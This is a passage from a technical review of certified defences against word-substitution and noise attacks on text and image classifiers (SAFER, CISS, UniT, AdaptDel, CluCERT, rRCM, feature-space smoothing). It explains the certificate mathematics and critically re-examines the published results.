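Let S(w) be the set of replacements that a synonym table permits for a word w. The attacker may replace any number of words at once, so a certificate has to cover every combination.

Researchers usually build synonym sets automatically from word vectors. Mao Ye and colleagues count two words as synonyms if their vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The resulting substitutions can be odd, such as "saw this cinematographic last nuit" in an altered film review that Muchao Ye and colleagues give as an example.

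### SAFER: a vote over random word replacements

SAFER makes each perturbed copy of a text by replacing every word w with a random draw from a second set, P(w). To build P(w), it collects all the words connected to w by a chain of synonyms. If there are more than K (100 by default), it keeps only the K closest to w.

The certificate depends on how much these sets overlap. Suppose an attacker replaces "film" with "movie". If P(film) and P(movie) share 98 of their 100 words, 98% of the random draws could have come from either set. For each word, let q(w) be the smallest overlap between P(w) and the set of any permitted replacement. Multiplying the overlaps for all the words in a text gives the share of perturbed copies that the attacker cannot affect, so no vote share can change by more than

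Q = 1 − the product of q(w) over all words.

The top class's probability p_A can fall by at most Q and the runner-up's probability p_B can rise by at most Q, so the label cannot change if p_A − p_B > 2Q.

With ten replaceable words and an overlap of 0.98 for each, Q is 0.18. In a two-class task, the winning label needs at least 68% of the vote for certification. With 50 such words, Q is 0.64 and even a unanimous vote is not enough. SAFER can still certify long reviews because many words have an overlap of exactly 1. If a chain of synonyms connects fewer than K words, they all have the same set P, so swapping one for another does not change the vote.

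This also explains the effect of K. With a small convolutional network on IMDB, a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative, K = 20 gave 88.47% smoothed accuracy but 65.58% certified accuracy. At K = 100 the figures were 88.09% and 81.16%. At K = 1,000 nearly every correct label had a certificate, but the random replacements were so far from the original words that smoothed accuracy fell to 67.54%. With BERT as the base classifier and K = 100, certified accuracy reached 87.35%.

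These figures depend heavily on the synonym table. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) tested SAFER with a more complicated table and reported a certified accuracy of 69.20% on IMDB. Longer chains of synonyms connected unrelated words, and in one comparison SAFER's accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82%.

### CISS: Gaussian noise on an encoded text

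Zhao and colleagues avoid random word replacements in their own method, CISS. A small convolutional encoder turns the text into a vector, Gaussian noise perturbs the vector, and a BERT-based classifier labels the result. The radius formula of Cohen and colleagues then applies to the encoded text. If R̂ is an upper limit on how far any permitted combination of synonyms can move the vector, the label is safe when

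R̂ ≤ R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

CISS finds R̂ using interval bound propagation (IBP). For each entry of the word vectors, IBP records the lowest and highest value that any permitted synonym could produce, and computes a range for every value in the next layer. The ranges are valid but can be too wide, because IBP does not track how values depend on each other. For example, if a and b always have the same value between 0 and 1, a − b is always 0, but IBP gives it a range from −1 to 1. The excess grows with each layer, which is why CISS uses IBP only for a shallow encoder. When Zhao and colleagues tried to certify BERT with IBP alone, the bounds were too loose to use.

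The training loss adds a hinge on the radius to the cross-entropy:

L + γ max(R̂ − R + μ, 0).

This hinge resembles the radius hinges for image classifiers, but its target is different for each text. With σ = 1, p_A = 0.9, R̂ = 1 and μ = 1, the radius R is 1.28 and the hinge is 0.72. The text already has a certificate, but training keeps increasing R until it exceeds R̂ by μ.

CISS had a certified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp, a dataset of restaurant reviews. SAFER had 69.20% and 80.63% with the same synonym table. Raising σ from 0.5 to 4 changed the Yelp result by only about 0.3 points. This makes sense because the encoder can learn to scale its output up or down, and only the size of the noise relative to that scale matters.

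### UniT's certificate in word-embedding space

UniT removes the encoder and adds Gaussian noise directly to BERT's word embeddings, the vectors that represent the individual words at the network's input. The certificate takes four steps:

1. For each word, find the permitted synonym whose embedding is farthest away, and call that distance dᵢ.
2. Compute R̂ = √(d₁² + … + dₙ²) for a text of n words.
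3. Add noise to the embeddings of the whole text many times and compute a lower confidence bound on p_A.
4. Certify the label if the bound exceeds 0.5 and R̂ is at most σΦ⁻¹(bound).

If three words can move by 0.3, 0.4 and 1.2 and the rest have no synonyms, R̂ is 1.3. At σ = 1, the winning label needs at least 90.3% of the vote.

This R̂ is the exact maximum, because the attacker can choose the farthest synonym for every word independently. The certificate is still conservative, because it covers every point within R̂ of the original embeddings and almost none of those points correspond to a real text. Long texts are hard to certify. If each of a hundred words can move by 0.3, then R̂ = 3, and certification requires 99.87% of the vote at σ = 1. Muchao Ye and colleagues use 9,000 noisy copies, which limits the certified radius to about 3.2σ even if all the copies agree.

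UniT can also train for random word replacements (synonym smoothing). It then uses SAFER's certificate unchanged and differs from SAFER only in its training loss. Under Gaussian smoothing, UniT differs from CISS in both the loss and the network structure.

### Building the loss

Let z be BERT's representation of the original text and z′ its representation of a perturbed copy. The copy has random synonyms under synonym smoothing and noisy embeddings under Gaussian smoothing. Ordinary training for either kind of vote computes the cross-entropy on z′ alone. UniT adds a penalty with these parts:

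- The distance term is ‖z′ − z‖, the plain ℓ2 distance.
- The margin term is −max(M(z + ε), 0), where M is the logit margin that the head gives a representation and ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν = 0.1. It lowers the loss as the margin grows, but is zero if the head labels z + ε wrongly.
- The sum of the distance term and α times the margin term has a floor ξ, below which the penalty does not fall.

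The penalty is therefore

max(‖z′ − z‖ − α max(M(z + ε), 0), ξ),

and the full loss is the cross-entropy plus β times this penalty. Muchao Ye and colleagues use α = 0.7, ξ = 0.6 and β = 1. Under Gaussian smoothing they also add the radius hinge from CISS.

The floor makes the penalty easier to picture. It has no gradient when the distance is less than

r = ξ + α max(M(z + ε), 0),

so z′ can move freely within a ball of radius r around z, and the ball grows with the margin. On IMDB, the average distance after training with cross-entropy alone was about 1.75. At that distance, the penalty behaves as follows:

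| Margin M | Allowed radius r | Penalty | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.6 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.4 | Reduces the distance and raises the margin |
| −1 | 0.6 | 1.75 | Reduces the distance only |

In the middle row, training can remove the penalty by reducing the distance to 0.95, by raising the margin to 1.64, or by doing some of each. In the last row, the head misclassifies the original text, so raising the margin slightly would not help. The loss relies on its cross-entropy term to correct the mistake.

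A perturbed copy can be misclassified while still inside the allowed radius, where the penalty is inactive, because the distance to the decision boundary also depends on the norm of w_y − w_j, the difference between the head's weight vectors. If that norm is 1, a text with a margin of 2 is 2 away from the boundary, which is exactly the allowed radius. A text with a margin of 0.5 is 0.5 away, but the penalty allows movement up to 0.95. If the norm is 2, even the text with a margin of 2 is only 1 away from the boundary. This affects how well the loss works but not the validity of the guarantee, because the certificate does not rely on the allowed radius.

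The noise ε is large but usually changes the margin little. In BERT's 768 dimensions, its typical length is 0.1 × √768 ≈ 2.8, which is more than synonyms move a representation on average. But its direction is random, so if w_y − w_j has a norm of 1, the noise usually changes the margin by only about 0.1. With two classes, it raises the margin as often as it lowers it. For a text with a comfortable margin, the average of the margin term is therefore almost the same as without noise.

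Fine-tuning BERT for three passes through the data under synonym smoothing usually took only ten minutes, even with the extra computation for the second input. Training for Gaussian smoothing took about 48 hours.

### Results with synonym smoothing

Muchao Ye and colleagues compared the loss with cross-entropy, which SAFER uses, and with two losses from adversarial training, PGD and TRADES. TRADES combines cross-entropy on the original input with a penalty on the difference between the original and attacked predictions. They used the datasets IMDB, Yelp, SST2 (short film reviews) and AG (news articles in four classes). All figures are certified accuracy in per cent.

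| Loss | IMDB | SST2 | Yelp | AG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (SAFER) | 85.36 | 91.65 | 97.19 | 93.78 |
| PGD | 87.52 | 90.28 | 97.86 | 93.98 |
| TRADES | 86.80 | 90.44 | 97.56 | 93.96 |
| UniT | 89.04 | 93.02 | 97.87 | 94.31 |

UniT scores highest on every dataset, leading the best alternative by 1.5 points on IMDB, 1.4 on SST2, 0.3 on AG and 0.01 on Yelp. The paper doesn't report variation across random seeds, so the smaller leads could easily be due to chance in training.

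The IMDB figures in this comparison are all multiples of 0.08%, which fits a sample of 1,250 reviews, the number Mao Ye and colleagues used for SAFER. If so, UniT's gain over cross-entropy amounts to 46 reviews, and each figure has a standard error of about 0.9 points from the choice of reviews alone. SAFER's own paper reports 87.35% for BERT on IMDB, compared with 85.36% here. Against the higher figure, UniT's lead would be 1.7 points instead of 3.7, although the two papers may have used different reviews and training settings.

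### The contribution of each term

In the most useful experiment for judging the combination, Muchao Ye and colleagues removed parts of the loss, using IMDB and synonym smoothing. They call accuracy on the original texts "natural accuracy".

| Terms added to cross-entropy | Certified accuracy (%) | Natural accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.36 | 86.03 |
| Distance between logits | 86.64 | 86.36 |
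| Distance between representations | 88.08 | 87.62 |
| Margin at z + ε | 85.92 | 87.42 |
| Distance and margin at z | 87.68 | 87.45 |
| Distance and margin at z′ | 85.76 | 85.71 |
| Distance and margin at z + ε | 89.04 | 87.87 |

Most of the gain comes from the distance term, which adds 2.7 points of certified accuracy on its own. The margin term adds 0.6 points on its own and 1.0 on top of the distance term, but that 1.0-point gain is only 12 reviews. Penalising representations also worked better here than penalising logits, as adversarial logit pairing does.

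The margin term helped least when it used the perturbed copy z′, possibly because cross-entropy already raises the margin of z′, while no other part of the loss trains the head on the original text. The natural accuracies fit this explanation, since they are higher in both versions that measure the margin at or near z. The 1.4-point gap between the versions with and without ε is harder to explain, because the noise should change the average margin very little in a two-class task.

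Certified accuracy exceeds natural accuracy in five of the seven rows. This could not happen if both were measured with the same classifier on the same texts, because a text counts towards certified accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly. The natural accuracies are not multiples of 0.08%, so they probably come from a different sample. They may also be for the base classifier, while the certified accuracies are for the vote. Either way, subtracting one column from the other does not give the share of texts that were classified correctly but not certified.

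The natural accuracies can still be compared with each other. The complete loss appears to have raised accuracy on original IMDB reviews by 1.8 points over cross-entropy on perturbed text. The experiment did not include a BERT model trained only on original text, so it does not show a gain over such a model.

Muchao Ye and colleagues also varied the form of the terms:

- Squaring the distance reduced certified accuracy from 89.04% to 87.36%.
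- Letting the margin term continue below zero, so that it also penalises mistakes, gave 86.64%.
- A conventional hinge, max(−M, 0), which penalises only mistakes, gave 86.24%.
- Replacing the margin term with the distance between logits gave 85.44%.

They argue that the margin term gives a clearer signal when it applies only to texts the head already labels correctly. MACER's radius hinge has a similar restriction.

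### Sensitivity to the hyperparameters

In the next experiment, Muchao Ye and colleagues changed one setting at a time and kept the others at their chosen values. They again measured certified accuracy on IMDB.

| Setting | Certified accuracy (%) at each value |
|---|---|
| Noise ν | 0.05: 87.44; 0.1: 89.04; 0.15: 88.08; 0.2: 86.96 |
| Margin weight α | 0.1: 88.08; 0.3: 88.72; 0.5: 88.24; 0.7: 89.04; 0.9: 89.04 |
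| Penalty weight β | 0.5: 88.40; 1: 89.04; 1.5: 88.24; 2: 83.60 |
| Floor ξ | 0: 86.40; 0.2: 86.96; 0.4: 87.92; 0.6: 89.04; 0.8: 88.34; 1.0: 87.44 |

When the penalty is too strong (β = 2), certified accuracy is lower than with cross-entropy alone. Setting the floor ξ to 0 keeps the penalty active until the distance is less than 0.7 times the margin, and lowers certified accuracy by 2.6 points. Letting representations move a little seems to help. The compactness loss of Nguyen and colleagues allows similar freedom by not penalising representations within an inner radius.

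The table supports the claim that the complete loss beats cross-entropy, since 14 of the 15 alternative settings exceed its 85.36%. The support for the margin term is much weaker, because only six of those settings beat the 88.08% scored by the distance term alone. The 89.04% result is also the highest in the table, and the paper does not mention a separate validation set for choosing the settings. If the best setting was chosen using the test data, the reported gain would be somewhat too large.

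### Accuracy under attack and on original text

Muchao Ye and colleagues measured resistance to an actual attack by running TextBugger, a standard attack program for text, on 1,000 test examples from each dataset. For each loss, the table gives percentage accuracy under attack, then natural accuracy.

| Dataset | PGD, attacked | TRADES, attacked | UniT, attacked | PGD, natural | TRADES, natural | UniT, natural |
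|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 62.0 | 57.8 | 72.7 | 87.1 | 84.8 | 86.9 |
| SST2 | 87.6 | 86.3 | 89.8 | 91.5 | 91.7 | 93.3 |
| Yelp | 92.4 | 91.9 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| AG | 85.5 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 93.7 | 94.3 | 92.9 |

UniT resisted the attack best on all four datasets, and its lead of more than ten points on IMDB is far too large to be sampling error. Its natural accuracy was 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than that of PGD and TRADES on SST2 and Yelp, but 0.8 to 1.4 points lower on AG. On IMDB it was about level with PGD and 2.1 points ahead of TRADES. With 1,000 examples, a difference of one point is close to the sampling error. The comparison also leaves out plain cross-entropy, so it cannot show whether the loss raises or lowers natural accuracy on SST2, Yelp or AG.

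On IMDB, accuracy under the TextBugger attack is 72.7%, much lower than the certified accuracy of 89.04%. The certificate guarantees a minimum only for the smoothed classifier, and only against replacements from its synonym table. TextBugger can also misspell words, and the attack may have targeted a single run of the network instead of a vote over many runs.

### Results with Gaussian smoothing

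Muchao Ye and colleagues found that training for Gaussian smoothing worked only with more than 100,000 training texts, so they reported results only for Yelp and AG. However, Zhao and colleagues had earlier obtained a CISS result on IMDB, which has 25,000 training reviews.

In this setting, Ye and colleagues define certified accuracy as natural accuracy multiplied by the certification ratio, which is the share of correctly labelled texts that also have a certificate. The last column below gives natural accuracy, calculated by dividing certified accuracy by this ratio. All figures are percentages.

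| Dataset | Method | Certified accuracy | Certification ratio | Natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | CISS | 88.60 | 94.37 | 93.9 |
| Yelp | CISS with UniT's loss | 89.22 | 95.15 | 93.8 |
| Yelp | UniT | 91.24 | 97.21 | 93.9 |
| AG | CISS | 82.47 | 94.48 | 87.3 |
| AG | CISS with UniT's loss | 82.93 | 94.86 | 87.4 |
| AG | UniT | 84.32 | 98.71 | 85.4 |

The new loss raised certified accuracy by only about half a point on each dataset and left natural accuracy almost unchanged. Removing the encoder raised certified accuracy by a further 2.0 points on Yelp and 1.4 on AG, but natural accuracy on AG fell by 2.0 points. UniT labelled fewer AG articles correctly but certified nearly all of those, so it certified more articles overall.

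The fall on AG therefore coincided with the new structure rather than the loss. The experiment does not include UniT's structure with cross-entropy alone, so the loss could still behave differently without the encoder. On Yelp, the CISS figure is also two points lower than the 90.58% in the original paper, and UniT is only 0.7 points ahead of that earlier result.

### Stricter and looser radius penalties

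The radius hinge has its own trade-off between accuracy and certificates. Muchao Ye and colleagues varied it by replacing R̂ in the training loss with a larger or smaller estimate. The strict version assumes that every entry of the vector can move as far as the most movable one, and the relaxed version assumes that every entry moves only as far as the least movable one. For three entries that can move by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, R̂ is 0.30, the strict estimate is 0.35 and the relaxed estimate is 0.17. These are the results on Yelp, in per cent:

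| Method | Radius penalty | Natural accuracy | Certification ratio | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISS | Relaxed | 96.34 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| CISS | Standard | 93.88 | 94.38 | 88.60 |
| CISS | Strict | 89.57 | 99.56 | 89.18 |
| UniT | Relaxed | 96.72 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| UniT | Standard | 93.86 | 97.21 | 91.24 |
| UniT | Strict | 90.37 | 99.15 | 89.60 |

The relaxed penalty certifies almost no text, but gives about 2.5 to 3 points higher natural accuracy than the standard penalty. The strict penalty certifies nearly every correct label but reduces natural accuracy by another 3.5 to 4.3 points. CISS has slightly higher certified accuracy with the strict penalty than with the standard one, while UniT does better with the standard penalty. Muchao Ye and colleagues attribute this to the loose bounds of IBP, which prevent CISS from finding a good balance.

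In this experiment, the standard and strict versions of CISS differ by only 0.6 points in certified accuracy but by 4.3 points in natural accuracy, so certified accuracy alone is not enough to compare them.

### A test for rescaling

UniT's penalty combines a raw distance with a logit margin, so it has the rescaling loophole. Suppose the network halves all its representations and doubles the head's weights. For the text with a distance of 1.75 and a margin of 0.5, the distance falls to 0.875 and the margin stays the same. The distance is now below the allowed radius of 0.95, so the penalty becomes zero even though no prediction has changed.

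Muchao Ye and colleagues measured how synonym replacements affected IMDB test reviews after each kind of training:

| Quantity | Cross-entropy | UniT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance ‖z′ − z‖ | 1.752 | 0.382 | 78% |
| Mean loss of margin, M(z) − M(z′) | 0.060 | 0.032 | 47% |
| Standard deviation of the margin change | 0.94 | 0.53 | 43% |

The reductions, and the standard deviations in the last row, are calculated from the published means and variances. The comparison that follows is an analysis of those figures, not a finding of the paper.

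UniT reduced the distance between representations by 78%, but it reduced the average loss of margin by only 47% and the standard deviation of that loss by 43%. If it had shrunk every movement equally and left the head unchanged, the loss of margin would also have fallen by 78%. The standard deviation matters more for the vote, because an average drop of 0.06 in the margin changes few labels, while a drop several times larger can change the label of a borderline text.

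Rescaling is one possible explanation, since smaller features with larger head weights would reduce the distance but not the change in margin. Another is that the penalty mostly removed movement parallel to the decision boundary, which was already harmless. The paper does not report the norms of the features and the head's weights, which would help to separate these explanations. BERT's design makes extreme shrinkage less likely, because its last layer normalises the representation before multiplying each entry by a trained factor. Rescaling also cannot account for the whole effect, because the change in margin became clearly smaller too.

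### Text certification in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has moved in several directions, and the results are hard to rank because the certificates cover different attacks. One line of research still regularises the network during training. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, penalise upper bounds on the first and second derivatives of a layer's output with respect to the word embeddings. If the embeddings change by δ, their theorem limits the change in output i to

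Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|,

where M bounds the first derivatives and T the second derivatives. Like a distance penalty, this limits how far synonyms can move a representation, but it uses bounds on the derivatives instead of sampled pairs of texts. Because M holds for every input, the first sum is already a valid limit, and the second can only loosen it. Any benefit from the second-derivative penalty must therefore come from its effect on training.

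Bouri and colleagues report gains of up to 23.4 points in "certified robust accuracy", but their experiments measure accuracy under specific attacks, on texts that the network labelled correctly beforehand. This measure leaves out the loss of accuracy on original text, which is large in some cases. For a convolutional network on IMDB, the new penalty raised accuracy under one attack from 84.3% to 92.3%, compared with penalising first derivatives alone, but lowered accuracy on original text from 90.2% to 79.4%. The share of all reviews labelled correctly under attack, which is the product of the two figures, fell from 76.0% to 73.3%. On Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions in ten topics, this share rose from 49.0% to 57.4%.

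They also point out that many certified defences assume the defender knows the attacker's synonym table, which is often unrealistic. SAFER, CISS and UniT all make this assumption. An edit-distance certificate doesn't need this assumption because it covers any change of up to r words, including insertions and deletions. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) obtains such certificates by taking a vote over copies of the text with words randomly deleted.

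If an attacker replaces r words and the noise deletes each word with probability ψ, all the replaced words disappear from a copy with probability ψʳ. The winning label's vote share can therefore fall by at most 1 − ψʳ. With ψ = 0.9 and p_A = 0.95, the label keeps a majority after five replacements but not necessarily after six. The deletion rate has to be high, which a long review can tolerate better than a ten-word sentence, so Huang and colleagues let the rate depend on the length of the text. They prove certificates that remain valid when an attack changes the length and therefore the rate.

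They report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This is a smaller change than it may seem, because the count grows extremely fast with r. For a 200-word text and a vocabulary of 30,000 words, about five more replacements multiply the count by 10³⁰.

The other main change is the use of large language models as base classifiers. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies ChatGPT-3.5 without access to its weights. It uses a language model to reduce the text to its most important words, makes copies with some of these replaced by synonyms, discards copies whose meaning seems to have changed, and takes a vote over the rest. The average certified radius was 1.58 words on SST2 and 3.51 on AG.

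These radii apply to the shortened text, but an attacker who changes the original could also change which words the model keeps. The proof also assumes that when two texts differ only in masked words, the method fills the gaps identically, but two different words may have different synonyms. Discarding copies creates a similar problem, because the bound on the change in votes applies to unfiltered samples, and changing the text could change which copies are discarded. The radii are therefore better read as estimates of stability than as guarantees for the full input.

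Neither Wang and colleagues nor Bouri and colleagues compare their methods with UniT. UniT's loss cannot be used with a model available only through an online service, because training on distance or margin requires access to the network's representations and weights.

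## Learning noise-stable representations before or apart from the classifier

UniT and the other losses described so far make a network stable while it learns to classify. Researchers can instead handle stability separately, in a training stage before classification or in a module added to a trained network. Several classifiers can then share one stable representation. Without class labels, however, the loss needs another way to keep different inputs apart.

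### Representation collapse

A network that gives every input the same representation has a distance penalty of zero. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, describe collapse as a failure in which distinct inputs become indistinguishable. Cross-entropy normally prevents this, because a constant representation would give every image the same class scores. But in their simplified mathematical model of classification, a small share of samples that cannot be labelled consistently was enough to cause collapse. Performance improved at first, then the classes slowly drew together. A stop-gradient could keep them apart.

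Training without labels needs an explicit safeguard against collapse, where every input gets the same representation. According to *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026), contrastive methods push the representations of different inputs apart, while some other methods block the gradient to one of the two copies of an input and pass the other through an extra network. A loss can also penalise low variance. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) shows that, with such a penalty, a collapsed representation gives a total loss of at least 0.99 times the penalty's weight, and proves that a lower loss is possible. Collapse therefore does not minimise the loss, although training could in principle still get stuck there.

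Another option is to train the network so that its representation of each noisy image matches the fixed representation that an already trained network gives the clean image. A constant output cannot match these targets because they differ between images.

### Aligning neighbouring points on a diffusion trajectory

A diffusion model turns noise into an image in many small steps, and the sequence of partly noisy images is a trajectory. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, use such trajectories to train a representation, without generating any images. One step of pre-training for their model, rRCM, works as follows:

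1. Take a clean image x and a single draw of noise ε, and make two copies, x + tε and x + t′ε, where t′ is the next noise level below t.
2. Pull the representation of the noisier copy towards that of the less noisy one, with a stop-gradient on the less noisy one.
3. Push it away from the representations of the other images in the batch at noise level t′.

This is called instance discrimination, because the network has to pick out the matching image from the batch. If c_ij is the cosine similarity between noisier copy i and less noisy copy j, the loss for image i is

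−log(exp(c_ii/τ) / Σⱼ exp(c_ij/τ)), with τ = 0.2.

The sum in the denominator penalises collapse to a constant representation. Lei and colleagues use 4,096 images per batch on ImageNet. At that batch size, a constant representation makes every cosine 1, so the loss is ln 4,096 ≈ 8.3. The loss is about 3.4 if the representations of matching copies coincide and those of different images are roughly at right angles.

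Lei and colleagues found that the network still tended towards trivial representations, which made training difficult, so they added a similar loss on clean images. This loss pulls together the representations of two altered versions of an image (cropped or recoloured, for example) and pushes those of different images apart.

Lei and colleagues align noisy copies with the clean image only indirectly, through a chain of small steps. When they aligned the two directly, as a distance penalty within classifier training usually does, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was lower, and it fell further as the gap between the two inputs grew.

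Pre-training alone provides no certificate, so Lei and colleagues next add a linear head and fine-tune the whole network on noisy, labelled images, separately for each σ, with cross-entropy and the consistency penalty of Jeong and Shin. The standard certificate of Cohen and colleagues then applies to the majority vote of the network's predictions on noisy copies of an image. With this fine-tuning loss, the same kind of network was difficult to train from scratch but converged smoothly after pre-training.

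The table shows the percentage certified accuracy on ImageNet and the time to certify one image. DensePure and DiffSmooth are diffusion-based methods that also take several votes for each noisy copy.

| System | Noisy copies | Time | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser | 10,000 | 3 min 52 s | 76.2 | 61.0 | 41.4 | 28.0 | 21.2 | 17.2 |
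| DensePure, 5 votes | 10,000 | 52 min 20 s | 77.8 | 64.6 | 38.4 | 23.0 | 18.4 | 14.0 |
| DiffSmooth, 15 votes | 10,000 | 5 min 35 s | 69.8 | 62.2 | 36.4 | 28.2 | 21.6 | 19.2 |
| rRCM | 10,000 | 6 s | 76.6 | 62.6 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 27.0 | 22.0 |
| rRCM, deeper network | 100,000 | 1 min 41 s | 77.4 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | 25.0 |

With the same number of noisy copies, rRCM is about 39 times as fast as the diffusion denoiser and 4 to 6 points more accurate at radii of 1.0 and above. The differences at smaller radii are within the sampling error for 500 test images. On CIFAR-10, rRCM beat the denoiser by 6.4 points at radius 0.5 and by 0.4 to 3.8 points at the other radii tested. It took 16 seconds per image, compared with 52 for the denoiser.

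rRCM's lead on ImageNet depends on which classifier is paired with the denoiser. Lei and colleagues chose a classifier that is the same size as their standard network and has 81.35% accuracy on clean images. Carlini and colleagues' original system used a stronger classifier and reached 71.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 64.0% for the deeper rRCM network. The speed advantage is more certain, because rRCM runs one network of 90 million parameters per noisy copy and needs no separate denoiser.

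That speed requires long pre-training. On ImageNet, it took 600,000 steps, or roughly 1,900 passes through the training images, followed by 150 passes of fine-tuning.

Each row of the table also combines the best results from several noise levels. With σ = 0.25, the deeper network reaches 77.4% at radius 0 but certifies no images at radius 1.0. The version that certifies 25.0% of images at radius 2.5 uses σ = 1.0 and has a smoothed accuracy of only 57.2%, so pre-training has not removed the usual trade-off between accuracy and radius.

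One reason is that the two copies in pre-training share noise, whereas the copies in a vote have independent noise. Lei and colleagues point out that copies with independent noise have similar but not identical content, and that they become less similar as σ rises. They tested this by freezing the pre-trained network and training only a linear head on clean images. ImageNet accuracy was 72.7% on clean images, 65.5% with noise of σ = 0.25, 55.6% at 0.5 and 44.9% at 1.0.

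### A certificate for the representation

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the representation itself. Let h(x) be an encoder's representation of x, rescaled to length 1, and let H(x) be the average of h(x + ε) over Gaussian noise. Their guarantee depends on a robustness score,

S = ½(1 + average cosine similarity between h(x + ε) and h(x)).

For any attack δ, the theorem states that

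cos(H(x + δ), h(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ‖δ‖/σ) − 1,

provided that the right-hand side is positive. It compares the clean representation without smoothing to the attacked representation with smoothing.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the average cosine similarity under noise is 0.8, so S = 0.9 and Φ⁻¹(S) ≈ 1.28. For an attack of length 0.25, the bound is 2Φ(1.28 − 0.5) − 1 ≈ 0.57. At length 0.5, it falls to 0.22. The bound guarantees a similarity above 0.5 for attacks shorter than about 0.30.

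The proof resembles the one for votes because S, like a vote share, averages a number between 0 and 1 over noisy inputs.

A collapsed encoder would have a perfect certificate. If every input has the same representation, then S = 1 and the guaranteed similarity is 1 for any attack. The theorem is therefore useful only if the representation still distinguishes between inputs, and Xia and colleagues rely on fixed targets for this. They keep a pre-trained encoder frozen and add two trainable parts:

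- A denoiser in front of the encoder learns to restore the clean image and to give the encoder an input whose representation is close to the clean one.
- A mapper after the encoder moves the result closer to the clean representation. Further terms in its loss preserve the mean and spread of the features and discourage any correction when there is no noise.

Training needs no labels. Xia and colleagues trained on 5,000 images from 50 ImageNet classes and tested on 2,500 others from the same classes. They tried CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, three existing encoders trained on images and text. The table gives results at σ = 0.5. An image counts as certified if the guaranteed cosine similarity is above 0.5.

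| Encoder | Added module | Average radius | Certified at length 0.25 (%) | Certified at length 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 0.101 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| CLIP | Yes | 0.455 | 94.3 | 37.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | No | 0.134 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | Yes | 0.514 | 98.1 | 56.4 |
| EVA-CLIP | No | 0.009 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | Yes | 0.363 | 74.0 | 22.0 |

The improvement is large, but the radii may be slightly overestimated. Xia and colleagues estimate S from 10,000 noisy copies and do not mention subtracting a margin for sampling error, which CERTIFY does for p_A. Using Hoeffding's inequality, a simple and conservative bound, would lower S from 0.9 to about 0.88 at α = 0.001, and the radius in the example above from 0.30 to 0.25.

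### From a feature guarantee to a label guarantee

A cosine similarity of 0.5 allows the representation to turn by 60 degrees, which could easily take it across a decision boundary, so the similarity alone does not determine a label. A label guarantee also needs a classifier head with known boundaries and a clean representation far enough from them.

Xia and colleagues work this out for a head that compares the representation with one unit vector per class, t_c, and chooses the class with the highest cosine similarity. The distance from h(x) to the boundary between the chosen class y and a rival k is

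d = (h(x) · t_y − h(x) · t_k) / ‖t_y − t_k‖,

which is the geometric margin again. The label is safe from this rival if the guaranteed cosine similarity exceeds √(1 − d²). With d now standing for the smallest such distance over all rivals, the certified radius for the label is

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹((1 + √(1 − d²))/2)).

The radius therefore grows when noise moves the representation less or when the margin is larger. Suppose the representation has a similarity of 0.8 to its own class vector and 0.2 to the nearest rival's, and the two class vectors have a similarity of 0.1 to each other. Then d ≈ 0.45, and the required similarity is 0.89. The earlier image has an average similarity of only 0.8 under noise, so it has no label certificate, although its feature certificate extends to 0.30. With an average similarity of 0.95, its label radius would be about 0.17.

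For classification, Xia and colleagues trained a head of this kind on the 50 ImageNet classes and compared their certificate with standard randomized smoothing, with the same encoders and added modules. The figures are percentages at σ = 0.5.

| Encoder | Certificate | Clean accuracy | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Feature-based | 95.9 | 86.7 | 72.6 | 50.0 |
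| CLIP | Standard | 95.6 | 86.8 | 73.3 | 53.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | Feature-based | 97.7 | 91.3 | 81.3 | 64.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | Standard | 97.6 | 91.3 | 80.9 | 67.6 |
| EVA-CLIP | Feature-based | 96.6 | 86.4 | 71.3 | 57.3 |
| EVA-CLIP | Standard | 96.4 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 54.5 |

The two certificates perform about equally well, so certifying features first does not clearly improve classification. Its advantage is that one protected encoder can serve several tasks.

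The label radii are surprisingly large compared with the feature radii. The wide margins between classes, which Xia and colleagues give as the reason, cannot fully explain this. At σ = 0.5, even the widest possible margin gives a label radius of 1.0 only if the average similarity is at least 0.954, and such an image would have a feature radius of at least 0.66. With EVA-CLIP, only 4.1% of images reached a feature radius of 0.625, yet 57.3% had a correct label certified at a radius of 1.0. The head produces a new vector before comparing it with the class vectors, so the label certificate probably uses the stability of that vector instead of the stability of the encoder's output. If so, part of the stability comes from a head trained with labels.

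The results were much weaker when Xia and colleagues used the encoders without a trained head to find the right caption for a photograph among those in COCO, a dataset of captioned images. With SigLIP 2 at σ = 0.25, accuracy was 67.7% on clean images, and certified accuracy was 60.1% at radius 0 and 20.6% at radius 0.25. The margins are narrow because many captions are similar.

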